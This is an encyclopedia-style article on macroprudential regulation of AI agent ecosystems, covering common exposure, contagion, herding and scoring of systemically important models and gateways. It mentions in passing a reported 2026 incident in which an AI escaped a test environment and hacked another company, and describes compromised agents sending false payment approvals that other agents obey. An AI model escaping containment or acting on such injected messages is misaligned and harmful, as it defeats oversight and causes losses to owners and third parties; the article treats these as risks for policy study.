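# Macroprudential Regulation of AI Agent Ecosystems

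## Banking supervision of the whole system, and why it is proposed for AI agents

Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the financial system as a whole stable, while the older microprudential regulation aims to keep each institution sound. Governments turned to the macroprudential approach after the 2008 crisis, in which heavily regulated banks got into trouble together. Central banks and some scholars now discuss similar rules for AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to act over many steps with limited human review. They worry that, as with the banks, agents that each pass their own safety checks could still fail as a group.

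### Sound banks, unsound system

The standard definitions come from *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000), by Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution that serves the world's central banks. He defined the microprudential objective as limiting the likelihood that each individual institution fails, and the macroprudential objective as limiting the cost of financial distress to the economy. He compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities. A macroprudential supervisor watches the value of the whole portfolio, so it matters greatly whether the securities tend to fall together. A microprudential supervisor gives each security equal and separate weight, and so has no reason to consider correlations.

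The two aims lead to different rules. A purely microprudential standard requires every bank to keep its chance of insolvency below the same figure. A macroprudential standard starts with a judgement of how likely and how costly a system-wide crisis would be, then uses it to set requirements for each bank, with stricter ones for banks whose failure would do more damage. Crockett thought that an occasional bankruptcy was no problem and that protecting every bank weakens market discipline.

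A banking system can be unsafe even when every bank in it is safe. Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues (2009), in *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation*, call the opposite assumption a fallacy of composition. When an asset becomes riskier, a careful bank sells some of it. But when many banks sell the same asset at once, its price collapses and all of them are worse off than before.

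Suppose ten banks each hold bonds worth 100 and owe 95, which leaves each with 5 of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. The rule is that capital must be at least 5% of assets. If bond prices then fall by 1%, each bank has assets of 99 and capital of only 4, so it decides to sell bonds and repay debt until its assets are down to 80, because 4 is 5% of 80. One bank could sell 19 of bonds without moving the market much, but the ten together are trying to sell 190. Suppose this pushes the price down by another 2%. Each bank loses about 2 more, half of its remaining capital, and must now shrink its assets to about 40. To do that, each bank must sell another 38 of bonds, twice as much as in the first round. No bank broke the rule or gambled, and a supervisor who inspected any one of them would have approved of every step. The losses grew because all ten followed the rule at the same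 time.

Crockett added that the distinction between microprudential and macroprudential regulation depends more on the objective than on the instrument. This also applies to AI. A daily limit on an agent's spending is microprudential if it is meant to protect the agent's owner, and macroprudential if the authority setting it has considered what would happen if a million agents reached it in the same hour.

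### From a committee minute to a toolkit

The word "macroprudential" was in use three decades before the financial crisis that made it famous. *The term "macroprudential"* (Clement, 2010) traced it to the minutes of a June 1979 meeting of the Cooke Committee, the forerunner of the Basel Committee, which now sets international bank standards. Lending to developing countries was growing fast, and in October a Bank of England paper pointed out that growth in each bank's lending could look sustainable when growth in the total was not. A working party's 1980 report to central bank governors used the word seven times in 14 pages. The governors left it out of their press communiqué because some feared it would suggest that supervisors had been doing their job badly. It first appeared publicly in 1986.

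The idea then mostly stayed inside central banks until Crockett's speech, after which the BIS promoted it steadily. Crockett's successor, Knight (2006), wrote in *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability* that the approach was gaining ground but still faced analytical, institutional and political hurdles. BIS work in these years separated two dimensions of system-wide risk. The time dimension is how risk builds up in a boom and causes losses in the bust. The cross-sectional dimension is how far institutions share the same exposures or depend on one another at a given moment. Clement notes that the debate before 2008 was largely about the time dimension, and that the crisis drew attention to the cross-sectional one through banks that were too big to fail. The cross-sectional dimension transfers most readily to AI agents. It is much less clear whether agents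 have anything like a credit cycle.

Interest in macroprudential policy rose abruptly after 2008. Clement's internet search in early 2010 found 123,000 references to "macroprudential" since January 2008, compared with about 5,000 in the previous eight years. The G20 governments endorsed the approach in 2009. Its long-time promoters tried to limit expectations. The 2014 BIS speech *Macroprudential frameworks* warned that financial cycles are too powerful for such policies to be the whole answer.

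Supervisors came out of this period with a set of tools, and writers on AI mostly draw on six of them.

- Through designation, an authority officially names the institutions whose failure would damage the whole system and puts them under stricter rules.
- Exposure reporting obliges firms to tell the authorities what they have traded and with whom.
- In a stress test, supervisors set out a severe but plausible scenario, such as a deep recession, and find out which banks would survive it.
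- Capital buffers, together with liquidity buffers of cash and quickly saleable assets, let a bank absorb a shock without dumping what it owns.
- Central clearing puts a central counterparty into every trade, as buyer to each seller and seller to each buyer, so that one trader's default does not land directly on its partners.
- Oversight bodies, such as the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the United States and the European Systemic Risk Board, watch the system as a whole, though the European body has no direct power of enforcement.

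Even in banking, there is little evidence on how well these tools work. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, point out that a typical OECD country is in a systemic crisis only one year in 43, and that the details differ every time. In 2008 nobody had an overview of the market for structured credit (securities built out of bundled loans), and the authorities learned only afterwards that they had needed this data. Banks also change their behaviour in response to new rules, so the pattern that a rule relied on may vanish once the rule is in force. Microprudential supervision is easier because data is plentiful, the rules are fairly stable and mistakes do little damage. Anyone who designs macroprudential rules for AI agents faces the harder macroprudential task, with hardly any past crises to learn from.

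### AI agents and agent ecosystems

An AI agent can send a payment order itself, while a chatbot can only draft one for a person to send. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) lists three features that distinguish agents from the language models they run on. First, the user sets the goal, but the agent works out the means and revises them as it learns more. Second, the agent can use software tools and recruit other AI systems as assistants. Third, it acts directly on outside systems, for instance by starting transactions and making payments. The paper calls the freedom to choose means "solution autonomy" and attributes the unpredictability of agents to it, because the user fixes only the goal.

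The amount of human review varies a good deal in practice. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) distinguishes four levels, from least to most autonomous: AI that recommends while a person decides, AI that acts only with a person's approval, AI that acts alone while a person can step in, and AI that operates with no human involvement. The macroprudential proposals matter most for the last two, where AI can act without a person's approval.

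An agent ecosystem is a large number of agents with different owners that interact or depend on the same models, tools and services. A traveller's booking agent may negotiate with an airline's sales agent, and both may run on the same base model (the trained model underneath an agent) in the same company's data centres. The base model and the data centres are nodes, which are parts of the ecosystem that others depend on. No single company sees the whole ecosystem. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which the developer knows which failures have been found in its model but not how customers will use it. The user knows how the model will be used but not about those failures, and the firms in between adapt the model and know only part of each.

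Good figures on deployment exist mainly for finance. In the Cambridge survey, 52% of 352 financial firms said they were adopting agentic AI, but this includes the 29% that were still running pilots. Only 23% had gone further. Adoption was higher among financial technology companies (57%) than traditional institutions (45%). For AI in general, four of the five most common uses were in the back office.

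The survey's limits matter more than usual for a question about systems. Participation was voluntary, so firms keen on AI were probably more likely to answer, and nobody checked the respondents' self-assessments. The sample leans towards small firms, since 129 of the 352 had fewer than 50 employees and only 19 had more than 50,000. It is therefore poor evidence about the giant banks whose failure would matter most. The data also date from October 2025 to January 2026, which is old for this technology. Most importantly, the 52% adoption figure is a share of firms. It does not show how many agents there are, what they have permission to do, or which agents deal with which, so a supervisor could not use it to find out whether finance yet has an agent ecosystem, in the sense of agents that really depend on one another.

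The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, found in October 2025 that these authorities' monitoring of AI was still at an early stage and lacked data and standard categories, according to PYMNTS's *FSB and BIS Warn Financial Authorities About Potential Risks of AI*.

### Why the fallacy of composition might apply

The case for a macroprudential view of agents is that regulators could repeat the error they made with banks, certifying each agent and assuming that the population is therefore safe. The case holds even if few agents are in use today. Danielsson and Uthemann forecast that a few large vendors will dominate AI, because training a model is expensive and talent and data are scarce. Firms that rely on the same vendors would then tend to form similar beliefs and take similar actions, including selling the same assets, and AI would let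 them do it faster. The risk is the same as in the ten-bank example, except that the firms share a model instead of a capital rule.

Economists have a second argument, based on incentives. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a population of AI-using firms in which one firm's failure can spread to others. Each firm pays for its own prevention but ignores the losses it would pass on, so it spends too little, and the shortfall grows in proportion to how far its failure would spread. Economists apply the same reasoning to pollution, and it gives a reason for public rules even when every firm is competent and well-meaning.

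The same work also makes the much stronger claim that the long-run probability of an irreversible disaster is the same under every policy of monitoring and intervention, and that only structural measures taken in advance can lower it. This conclusion depends on the premise that monitoring cannot change the rate at which irreversible events begin. A monitor that pauses a transfer or a deletion before the agent completes it does lower that rate, so the result does not hold in such cases. The incentive argument is safer to rely on.

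### Two projects under one name

People who call for macroprudential regulation of AI may want financial supervisors to extend their existing rules to the agents that banks, insurers and traders use. Or they may want governments to apply ideas from bank regulation to AI agents in general, including those that write software, book travel or run a warehouse.

The first project is well under way, led by official bodies. In November 2024 the FSB warned that AI could raise systemic risk through reliance on a few suppliers, correlated markets, cyber attacks and poor models. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for the stability of the whole system, published *Financial Stability in Focus*. It states the macroprudential premise that risks to stability can arise from the collective behaviour of firms even where each firm manages its own risks well.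 *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) points to the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act of 2022, which already covers critical technology suppliers to financial firms. The FSB published draft guidance on agents in June 2026 and a final version on 15 October.

That guidance is less macroprudential than its origin suggests. CNA, the Singapore broadcaster, reported that the June draft was non-binding and proposed limits on what agents may do, with human approval for high-risk actions such as large transactions. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final text recommends closer human oversight in riskier uses and drops a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". These precautions are sensible for a single bank, but a firm can follow all of them and still run its agents on the same base model as all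 its competitors, which is a system-wide risk of the kind Crockett described.

The second project has advocates but no comparable institutions behind it. In 2023, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman called for "technoprudentialism", a version of macroprudential policy for AI as a whole. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues examined finance, content platforms and data protection, and concluded that autonomous AI creates new systemic risks in regulated activities. They argue, however, that its governance cannot copy existing models and that regulation has to reach back along the supply chain to developers.

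Supervising AI agents in finance is different from applying the same approach to agents elsewhere. A bank supervisor who objects to an agent can act through the bank, which needs a licence, files reports and holds capital. The owner of a coding agent has no such supervisor. Bank losses are also financial, whereas agents outside finance can corrupt medical records or cut off a water supply. Success in finance would therefore be little evidence that the approach works elsewhere. Yet the pressure to supervise agents in finance comes partly from events outside it. CNA lists, among the events that alarmed policymakers, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

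### Three questions for each tool

Both projects rest on an analogy with banking, which may hold for some tools but not others. Whether it holds for a given tool depends on what purpose the tool serves in banking, what conditions it needs to serve that purpose, and whether agent ecosystems meet those conditions.

People who propose stress tests or a clearing house for AI tend not to ask whether the conditions that make these tools work in banking also hold for agents. Trade reporting, for example, helps supervisors because a trade has a price, a date and two parties with legal names. Without those, a supervisor could collect millions of reports and still not know who depends on whom. Agents make such conditions harder to meet for three reasons: they can act faster than a human supervisor can respond, reliable information about why they acted is often missing, and their owners may be anyone,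 in any country, with or without a licence.

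## What makes the failure of AI agents systemic

The case for applying system-wide rules to AI agents rests on three premises:

- Agents share exposures. Many run on the same model or use the same service, so one fault can hit them all at once.
- Failures spread from one agent to another.
- No owner bears the full cost of a failure, so each owner spends too little on preventing it.

Advocates conclude from common exposure, contagion and underinvestment that rules which check one firm at a time are not enough. One of these premises could be false and the others still true. Either common exposure or contagion could bring down many agents without the other. Underinvestment explains why the agents' owners would not solve the problem themselves.

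Suppose 1,000 companies each have one AI agent that buys their supplies. Of these agents, 600 run on base model A, 300 on B and 100 on C. 800 of them also pay through the same payment gateway, a service that passes payment orders on to banks. The companies chose their models and gateways separately, and most know nothing of one another. Still, a fault in A can stop 600 agents, an outage at the gateway can stop 800, and at least 400 agents depend on both.

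### Common exposure

Suppose 1,000 purchasing agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, for instance by ordering from a fraudulent supplier. If the failures are independent, about 10 agents fail per day, with a standard deviation of about 3, and more than 20 fail on fewer than one day in 500. A small support team could cope with that. If the 1% instead comes from a single fault that all the agents share, the average is still 10 failures a day, but no agents fail on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 fail on the other day. Testing a single agent would not distinguish the two cases, because its failure rate is 1% in both.

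Splitting the agents between models helps only partly. If A, B and C each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others, all 1,000 agents fail together on only one day in a million. But 600 or more still fail about one day in 100, and the chance that at least one model fails rises from 1% to almost 3%. The standard deviation of the number of agents failing per day falls from about 100 to about 67, which is still more than 20 times what it would be if each agent failed independently.

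Two Federal Reserve researchers, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a general version of this. They split each agent's losses into a part of its own and a part from a shock that strikes every agent on the shared model. They then calculate the expected shortfall, which is the average loss over the worst few percent of cases. As the number of agents grows, their own losses average out but the shared part does not. The expected shortfall per agent therefore stops falling at a floor of

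Mp/(1 − τ) + μ

where M is the size of the shock, p its probability, μ the average of an agent's own losses, and 1 − τ the share of cases that count as the worst. (The formula needs p to be no larger than 1 − τ.) In their illustration μ is 0.15, and 3% of the time a shock costs every agent another 1, so the average loss is 0.18. Among the worst 5% of cases, however, three in five include the shock, and the floor is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. A simulation with up to 2,048 agents settled at 0.752.

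In another simulation, Nagaraj and Lee worked out the buffer that customer-service agents would need to cover their recoverable financial losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. A single agent needed $2,245. With 256 independent agents the figure fell to $153 each, because a bad day for one agent was usually an ordinary day for the rest. With 256 agents on one base model it was $782 each, about five times as much. (They use dollars for the comparison, although they argue that AI agents have no real counterpart to bank capital.)

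The factor of five should not guide policy, because it depends on inputs that Nagaraj and Lee chose as plausible rather than estimated from data, such as a 3% chance of an attack and a correlation of 0.55 between the agents' exposure to it. They also call the paper preliminary and present it as their own view, not the Federal Reserve's. The theorem is more reliable than this estimate because it requires only that some shock hits all the agents together.

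The main uncertainty is how often agents that share a model fail together. A flawed update to a model might make all 600 purchasing agents that run on it misread invoices, or only the few that deal in foreign currencies, because the agents differ in their instructions, tools and permissions. The risk is also hard to estimate from past failures, since a supervisor may have seen the whole population fail only once, or never.

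A reasonable argument for concentration is that a large developer can afford more testing. If A had a fault on only one day in 1,000, moving all the agents to A would cut the average number of failures from 10 a day to 1. This would reduce average harm if 1,000 simultaneous failures do 1,000 times the harm of one. It may increase average harm if hospitals and factories all run short on the same day and nobody has stock to lend them, because harm then grows faster than the number of failures.

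Attackers make concentration more dangerous. Breaking model A may require no more resources than breaking model C, but it gives an attacker access to 600 agents instead of 100. Nagaraj and Lee find that the loss floor rises with the number of agents when the attacker's gain grows with that number but the resources needed for the attack do not.

The evidence that agents will share exposures comes mostly from the market for AI, not from observed failures. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a workshop survey which suggested that concentration arises above all in models and computing power, where financial firms have few alternatives. The survey covered only the organisers' professional network, so it is weak evidence on its own. OSFI, Canada's bank supervisor, reports that participants in a Canadian workshop also named shared infrastructure as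 one way AI could threaten financial stability.

In a report published by the ESRB (2025) in December, its scientific advisers Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) name five features of AI that could amplify systemic risk in finance: concentration and barriers to entry, model uniformity, difficulty of monitoring, excessive trust, and speed. They trace the risks to market failures, including fixed costs and network effects, which favour large suppliers. Concentration and uniformity both lead to common exposure. Speed matters more once trouble has started, and poor monitoring and excessive trust help explain why owners might not protect themselves.

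### Contagion

Agents that share no fault can still fail together if failures spread between them. Nagaraj and Lee track how many other agents each failed agent directly brings down, as epidemiologists track how many people each patient infects. The average is called the branching ratio. Suppose each purchasing agent has technical links, such as shared passwords or software tools, to c = 4 others, and a failure passes along each link with probability q = 0.2. The branching ratio is then cq = 0.8, so one failed agent brings down 0.8 others on average, those bring down 0.64 more, and so on. Outbreaks die out when the ratio is below 1, and in this example the total averages about 5 failed agents, including the first.

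Harm can also spread through messages between agents. A compromised agent might tell another that head office has approved an urgent payment. The second agent, though neither faulty nor hacked, then makes the payment using its own legitimate permissions. If each agent can message c' = 3 others and each message succeeds with probability p = 0.1, this adds 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the branching ratio. The ratio rises from cq = 0.8 to cq + c'p = 1.1, so each round of failures is on average 10% larger than the last.

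At a ratio of 1.1, most outbreaks still die out because the first few failures happen not to spread. But in a very large population, about 18% of outbreaks grow until they reach about 18% of the agents. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of 4,000 agents, large outbreaks reached 31% of the population at a ratio of 1.2 and 64% at 1.6. An inspector who checked only passwords and software would have found a ratio of 0.8 and passed the whole system as safe.

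The sum is correct only if an agent that has acted on a false message can then spread harm through both kinds of link. If it can pass on only the message, the correct figure is the larger of 0.8 and 0.3, and the outbreak dies out. Nagaraj and Lee think that agents in a shared workspace can usually spread harm through both, because the harmful act is often writing something that other agents will read. They advise supervisors to use the sum because it gives an earlier warning.

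Dividing agents into isolated groups limits how far one failure can spread. At a branching ratio of 2, a large outbreak reaches 80% of an undivided population but only 5% of one divided into 16 equal groups. This works only if the groups cannot message each other, and an attacker who gets into all 16 at once can still reach 80% of the population. Using different models also helps, since a software attack on one model often fails on another. It may help less against false messages, because a convincing story about an urgent payment exploits the job that all purchasing agents share.

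The formula also assumes that links form at random, but in real networks they do not. In the purchasing example, 800 agents share one gateway, and hubs like this tend to raise the branching ratio. But the ratio falls if the agents that share software are also the ones that exchange messages, because the two kinds of link then overlap. Nobody knows which effect is larger. People can also spread trouble. The ESRB's advisers warn that users who cannot see how an AI system reaches its decisions may start a run when they discover a flaw in it.

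### Moving together without a shared model

Nagaraj and Lee argue that it may not be enough for owners to reduce common exposure by using different models. They consider agents that share no model, instructions or tools, but that adjust their behaviour to what the others are doing, giving the others a weight λ. As long as λ stays the same, following the others multiplies any shared shock by 1/(1 − λ), so a weight of 0.5 doubles it, but it does not create a shared shock, because the agents' separate mistakes still cancel out.

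The outcome is different if agents defer to each other more under stress. A purchasing agent might normally compare prices carefully, but during a shortage it might see the others ordering three months' supplies and do the same. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, λ is 0.1 in normal times and 0.6 during the 3% of the time when conditions are bad. The average loss per agent is 0.15/0.9, or 0.167, in normal times and 0.15/0.4, or 0.375, in bad ones. Because all the agents do worse at once, the average loss over the worst 5% of cases is 0.292, compared with 0.173 overall, and adding more agents does not reduce that worst-case average.

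Bad conditions that the agents share are another form of common exposure, but buying different models would not remove it. Splitting the agents into 16 separate groups would cut the excess over the average loss from 0.119 to 0.023 if conditions were independent across groups, but in a general panic they would not be.

All of this depends on agents deferring more when conditions are bad, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture and no experiment has tested. An experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), which Nagaraj and Lee summarise, provides some evidence on whether language models follow others at all. Hansen and Lee repeated a classic study of financial professionals with language models as the traders. In studies of this type, traders buy or sell an asset one after another. Each has a private signal about the asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. Herding means ignoring one's own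 signal to follow the others, and an information cascade occurs when trader after trader does this.

The models herded less than human professionals. They followed their own signals 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, and cascades appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions, compared with roughly 20% of the professionals' decisions.

Other results from the same work are less reassuring. When Hansen and Lee told the models to maximise profit, as a firm might, the models began to join profitable cascades, though they passed up most of them. They also joined more unprofitable ones. How much agents defer therefore depends partly on their owners' instructions. Hansen and Lee also swapped the colours of the signals, so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, and restated the probabilities in full. About a quarter of all decisions were then plain errors, such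 as buying on bad news, and cascades became more common.

The colour test may matter more for systemic risk than the low rate of herding. Each trader in the experiment had its own signal, so traders who ignored one another could still act differently. Trading agents in real markets often read the same news. If they also share a habit such as treating red as bad, they will make the same mistake at the same time without copying one another.

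Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (16 November 2026) that bank deposits could be exposed to this kind of parallel behaviour. Until now a customer had to order each transfer, but an agent could move the money as soon as it detected a better interest rate elsewhere or a sign of trouble at the bank. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports Barr as saying that if many customers used similar agents, bank runs could unfold in minutes, before banks could raise cash or regulators could step in. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he saw a similar danger in trading if traders rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data.

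Such a run can happen even when every agent works properly. Each one does what a careful depositor would want, and the bank gets into trouble because they all do it at once. The ten banks that sold bonds to meet the same capital rule had the same problem.

Barr was warning of a possible run and had no example of one. He said large banks already see agents trying to act on customers' accounts and cannot confirm that the customer agreed, but he named no banks and gave no figures. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's latest stability report cited AI as a risk. The worries it lists from that survey are cyberattacks, complex financing and disappointing AI profits, so the figure is weak evidence of concern about deposit agents. Barr also called for strict authentication, consent to each specific action and technical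 limits on agents. Authentication and consent would keep out impostors, but they would not slow a run by agents whose owners had all agreed.

### Why owners underinvest in prevention

These risks need special rules because owners don't have enough reason to remove them. At the branching ratio of 0.8 used earlier, one failure leads on average to four more. Suppose that each failure costs the owner of the failed agent $200,000, and that a given agent has a 1% chance per year of starting such a chain. Its owner could remove that chance for $5,000 a year. This would save all the owners together $10,000 a year, which is 1% of the $1 million that five failures cost. But the owner who pays for it would save only $2,000 a year, so neither that owner nor the other 999, who face the same choice, would buy it.

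Nagaraj and Lee derive this incentive argument in a model of cyberattacks. It does not apply when failures spread too little to justify the cost of the measure. At a branching ratio of 0.5, for example, one failure causes only one more on average, and the $5,000 measure would save everyone combined only $4,000. The owner would be right not to buy it, and a rule requiring it would waste money.

Economists usually suggest making owners pay for the harm they cause to others. In the example, full liability would close the gap if the victims could prove which agent started the chain and its owner could pay $1 million. Contagion makes this hard to prove, because the fifth company in the chain may know only which agent passed the failure on to it.

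The developer of model A has more reason to be careful than any single owner, because it could lose 600 customers over one bad fault. This weakens the argument where the fault lies in the shared model, but much less where harm spreads through passwords and messages. The developer also loses only its own sales, unless contracts or courts make it pay for the supplies that fail to arrive. The ESRB's advisers also point to information asymmetries and bounded rationality. An owner who cannot see a model's weaknesses, or who trusts it too much, may spend too little even on protecting itself.

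### Do the premises justify system-wide rules?

Rules for individual firms can still help a lot. A rule that no agent may make a payment based only on another agent's claim would lower p for everyone, and supervisors could enforce it one firm at a time. But a firm cannot control how many others depend on the same node, and usually cannot find out.

Suppose every company whose agent runs on A sensibly arranges B as a fallback. When A goes down, 600 agents switch to B at once. B now has to serve 900 agents instead of 300, and it may go down too. Only someone who could see all 1,000 agents would have known that the companies had the same backup plan. The conclusion is therefore well supported for common exposure, but for contagion it depends on branching ratios that nobody has measured.

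It is less clear which system-wide rules should follow. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a shared fault, contagion and mutual deference all look much the same in total loss figures, because in each case many agents do badly at once. But the remedies differ. A wider range of models reduces the damage from a shared fault and slows some kinds of contagion, but does nothing about deference.

The mix of risks probably also varies by field. Nagaraj and Lee expect coding agents with shared passwords to face both shared faults and contagion. Hospital triage assistants that don't interact with one another would mainly face shared faults. To find out which mechanism is causing joint failures, a supervisor would need something close to an experiment, such as changing which agents may message each other and checking whether joint failures become rarer.

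## Deciding which systems are systemically important

Strict rules are expensive, so bank supervisors keep the strictest for the institutions whose failure would do the most damage. An international committee identifies these among the world's largest banks by calculating a score for each bank every year. In the United States, a council of regulators decides case by case which other financial companies qualify. An authority for AI agents could copy either approach, but it would also have to decide what kind of thing to put on its list.

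### Scoring banks by formula

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2019) divides a bank's importance into five categories, each worth 20% of the score:

- size: total exposures, which are roughly everything the bank owns or has committed itself to lend
- interconnectedness: what the bank and other financial institutions owe one another, plus the securities it has issued
- substitutability: how hard the bank would be to replace, judged by the payments it handles, the assets it keeps in custody for others and the securities issues it underwrites
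- complexity: privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value and securities held for trading or sale
- cross-border activity: claims and debts outside the home country

A bank's score on each measure is its share of the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks, in hundredths of a percent. A bank with 3% of the sample's exposures scores 300 for size. The Committee averages the scores within each category and then averages the five category scores.

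Its worked example is an imaginary bank that scores 250 for size, 208 for interconnectedness, 392 for complexity and 62.5 for cross-border activity. The bank would score 837 for substitutability, mostly because it holds a fifth of all assets in custody, but the Committee caps that category at 500. The final score is 283.

Any bank above 130 points counts as globally systemically important. The Committee sorts these banks into buckets 100 points wide, and a higher bucket means a larger surcharge, which is extra capital on top of the normal requirement. The imaginary bank's surcharge is 1.5%. Without the cap, it would have scored 350 and been one bucket higher. The Committee introduced the cap because banks that dominated payments, underwriting or custody were scoring higher than it had intended.

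The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. It covers the consolidated group (the parent company and all its subsidiaries), so a bank cannot get off the list by dividing its business among subsidiaries. Supervisors may overrule the formula, but only in rare cases and with documented evidence. The Committee has revised the details twice since 2011, but BIS's *The G-SIB framework* notes that the fundamental features have stayed the same.

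### Designation case by case

The Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate a "nonbank financial company", such as an insurer, for supervision by the Federal Reserve. The Council has no formula for deciding which companies to designate. Each designation requires two-thirds of the votes, including the vote of the Treasury secretary, who chairs the Council. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) counts four designations, all in 2013 and 2014: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the finance company General Electric Capital. None of the four is still designated.

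MetLife challenged its designation as systemically important in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the Council had ignored or abandoned two definitions in its own guidance. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016), one error was that the Council never analysed MetLife's vulnerability to financial distress. The Council had also refused to consider what designation would cost the company, and Courthouse News reports that the judge needed no further grounds to cancel the decision. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal after a change of administration.

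The Council's guidance has changed with administrations too. In 2019 the Council promised to address risky activities across the whole market first, and to designate a single company only if that failed. It also promised to weigh costs against benefits and to assess how likely the company was to get into distress. It removed all three commitments in 2023. In March 2026 it proposed to restore them and to tighten the definition of a threat. The 2023 guidance covered events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy. The proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would require a threat of severe damage to the broader economy. Companies would also normally get 180 days to fix a problem before an in-depth review. According to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the July meeting, the Council was still working on the final version.

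The Council has hardly used the power under either approach. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) reports that the Council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council explained that it had selected no company for designation. The government auditors accepted that other committees were watching for risks and suggested changing the charter. That period includes the first eight months of the looser 2023 guidance, so loosening the test did not quickly produce designations.

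The American approach would be especially hard to apply to AI, because a council bound by the 2026 proposal would have to estimate how likely a base model is to fail, with hardly any past failures to go on. The proposal would let the Council consider risks without historical precedent, but a developer's lawyers would attack any estimate, much as MetLife accused the Council of "unsupported guesswork". The Basel score avoids this problem because it leaves out the likelihood of failure.

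The Council's limited legal authority is a more basic obstacle. It can designate a nonbank company only if the company is primarily engaged in financial activities, which excludes a typical model developer or cloud company, no matter how many banks rely on it. The Council's separate power over systemically important payment and clearing systems might cover a gateway for agents' payments.

### What should go on the list?

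With a bank, the same company causes the damage, holds the capital and answers to the supervisor. With agents, these roles are separate. In the example of 1,000 purchasing agents, a fault in base model A stops 600 of them, but any report or fine has to come from a company, such as the model's developer. A list of models would also soon be out of date, because a developer may replace its model within months. A flaw in how a developer trains its models may reappear in the next one. Scoring a developer across all its models would follow the Basel Committee's rule for consolidated groups.

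The developer is still the wrong choice for some failures. A deployer, a firm that adapts a model for a particular job, often sits between the developer and the user. Reed and colleagues observe that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they customise the model for the settings where the harm occurs. If one deployer had supplied 500 of the purchasing agents, all with the same instructions, a mistake in those instructions could affect customers of models A, B and C.

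A payment gateway is the easiest case because it is a company that provides one service and knows its customers. A protocol, the published rules by which agents exchange messages, is much harder because it has authors but may have no operator, and a flaw in it reaches everyone who follows it. The same is true of a software library, which is ready-made code that programmers build into their own products.

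The most workable approach is probably to score every kind of node and then give the duties to whichever companies can reduce the risk. Reed and colleagues argue for a similar approach, in which the regulated user stays primarily responsible and suppliers have duties that match their knowledge and control.

### Scoring the purchasing agents

Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 purchasing agents use the same free library to read invoices. A supervisor scores five nodes on three measures: the computing power used to train the node, the number of agents that depend on it, and the number of those agents that could not replace it within a day. As in the Basel method, each node's score on a measure is its share of the total. The supervisor weights the measures in two ways. The first favours capability, with 60% on training compute and 20% on each of the other measures. The second favours connection,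 with 20% on training compute and 40% on each of the others. All the inputs are invented.

| Node | Share of training compute | Agents that depend on it | Agents that could not replace it in a day | Score, capability weighting | Score, connection weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 600 | 60 | **41** | 23 |
| Model B | 30% | 300 | 40 | 21 | 12 |
| Model C | 10% | 100 | 20 | 7 | 4 |
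| Payment gateway | 0% | 800 | 480 | 14 | 28 |
| Invoice library | 0% | 900 | 600 | 17 | **33** |

The library has 900 of the 2,700 dependencies (33%) and 600 of the 1,200 hard-to-replace ones (50%). With the connection weighting, it scores 0.4 × 33 + 0.4 × 50 = 33 and ranks first, while Model A falls from first to third, behind the gateway. If the three measures count equally, Model A beats the library by only 29 to 28. In general, Model A ranks first if training compute gets more than about 32% of the weight, and the library ranks first if compute gets less.

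The two rankings use the same facts about the agents but weight them differently, and the choice of weights is a judgement about which failures matter most. A supervisor worried about a very capable model causing harm by itself would give more weight to compute, while one worried about common exposure would give more weight to dependence.

Scoring systems by their share of all dependencies also creates a technical problem that the Basel method mostly avoids, because banks do broadly the same kinds of business. A model and a gateway do different jobs, and each agent needs both. If the supervisor adds a cloud provider that hosts all 1,000 agents, the total number of dependencies rises to 3,700 and A's share drops from 22% to 16%, although A is as dangerous as before. Scoring models only against models and gateways only against gateways would fix this, but the supervisor would no longer have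 a single ranking.

### The criteria so far

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the capability weighting. Article 51 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and defines them mainly by "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Its developer must then evaluate the model, test it against attacks and report serious incidents. Dependence on a model plays a secondary role, in that the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold and may consider how many business users it has.

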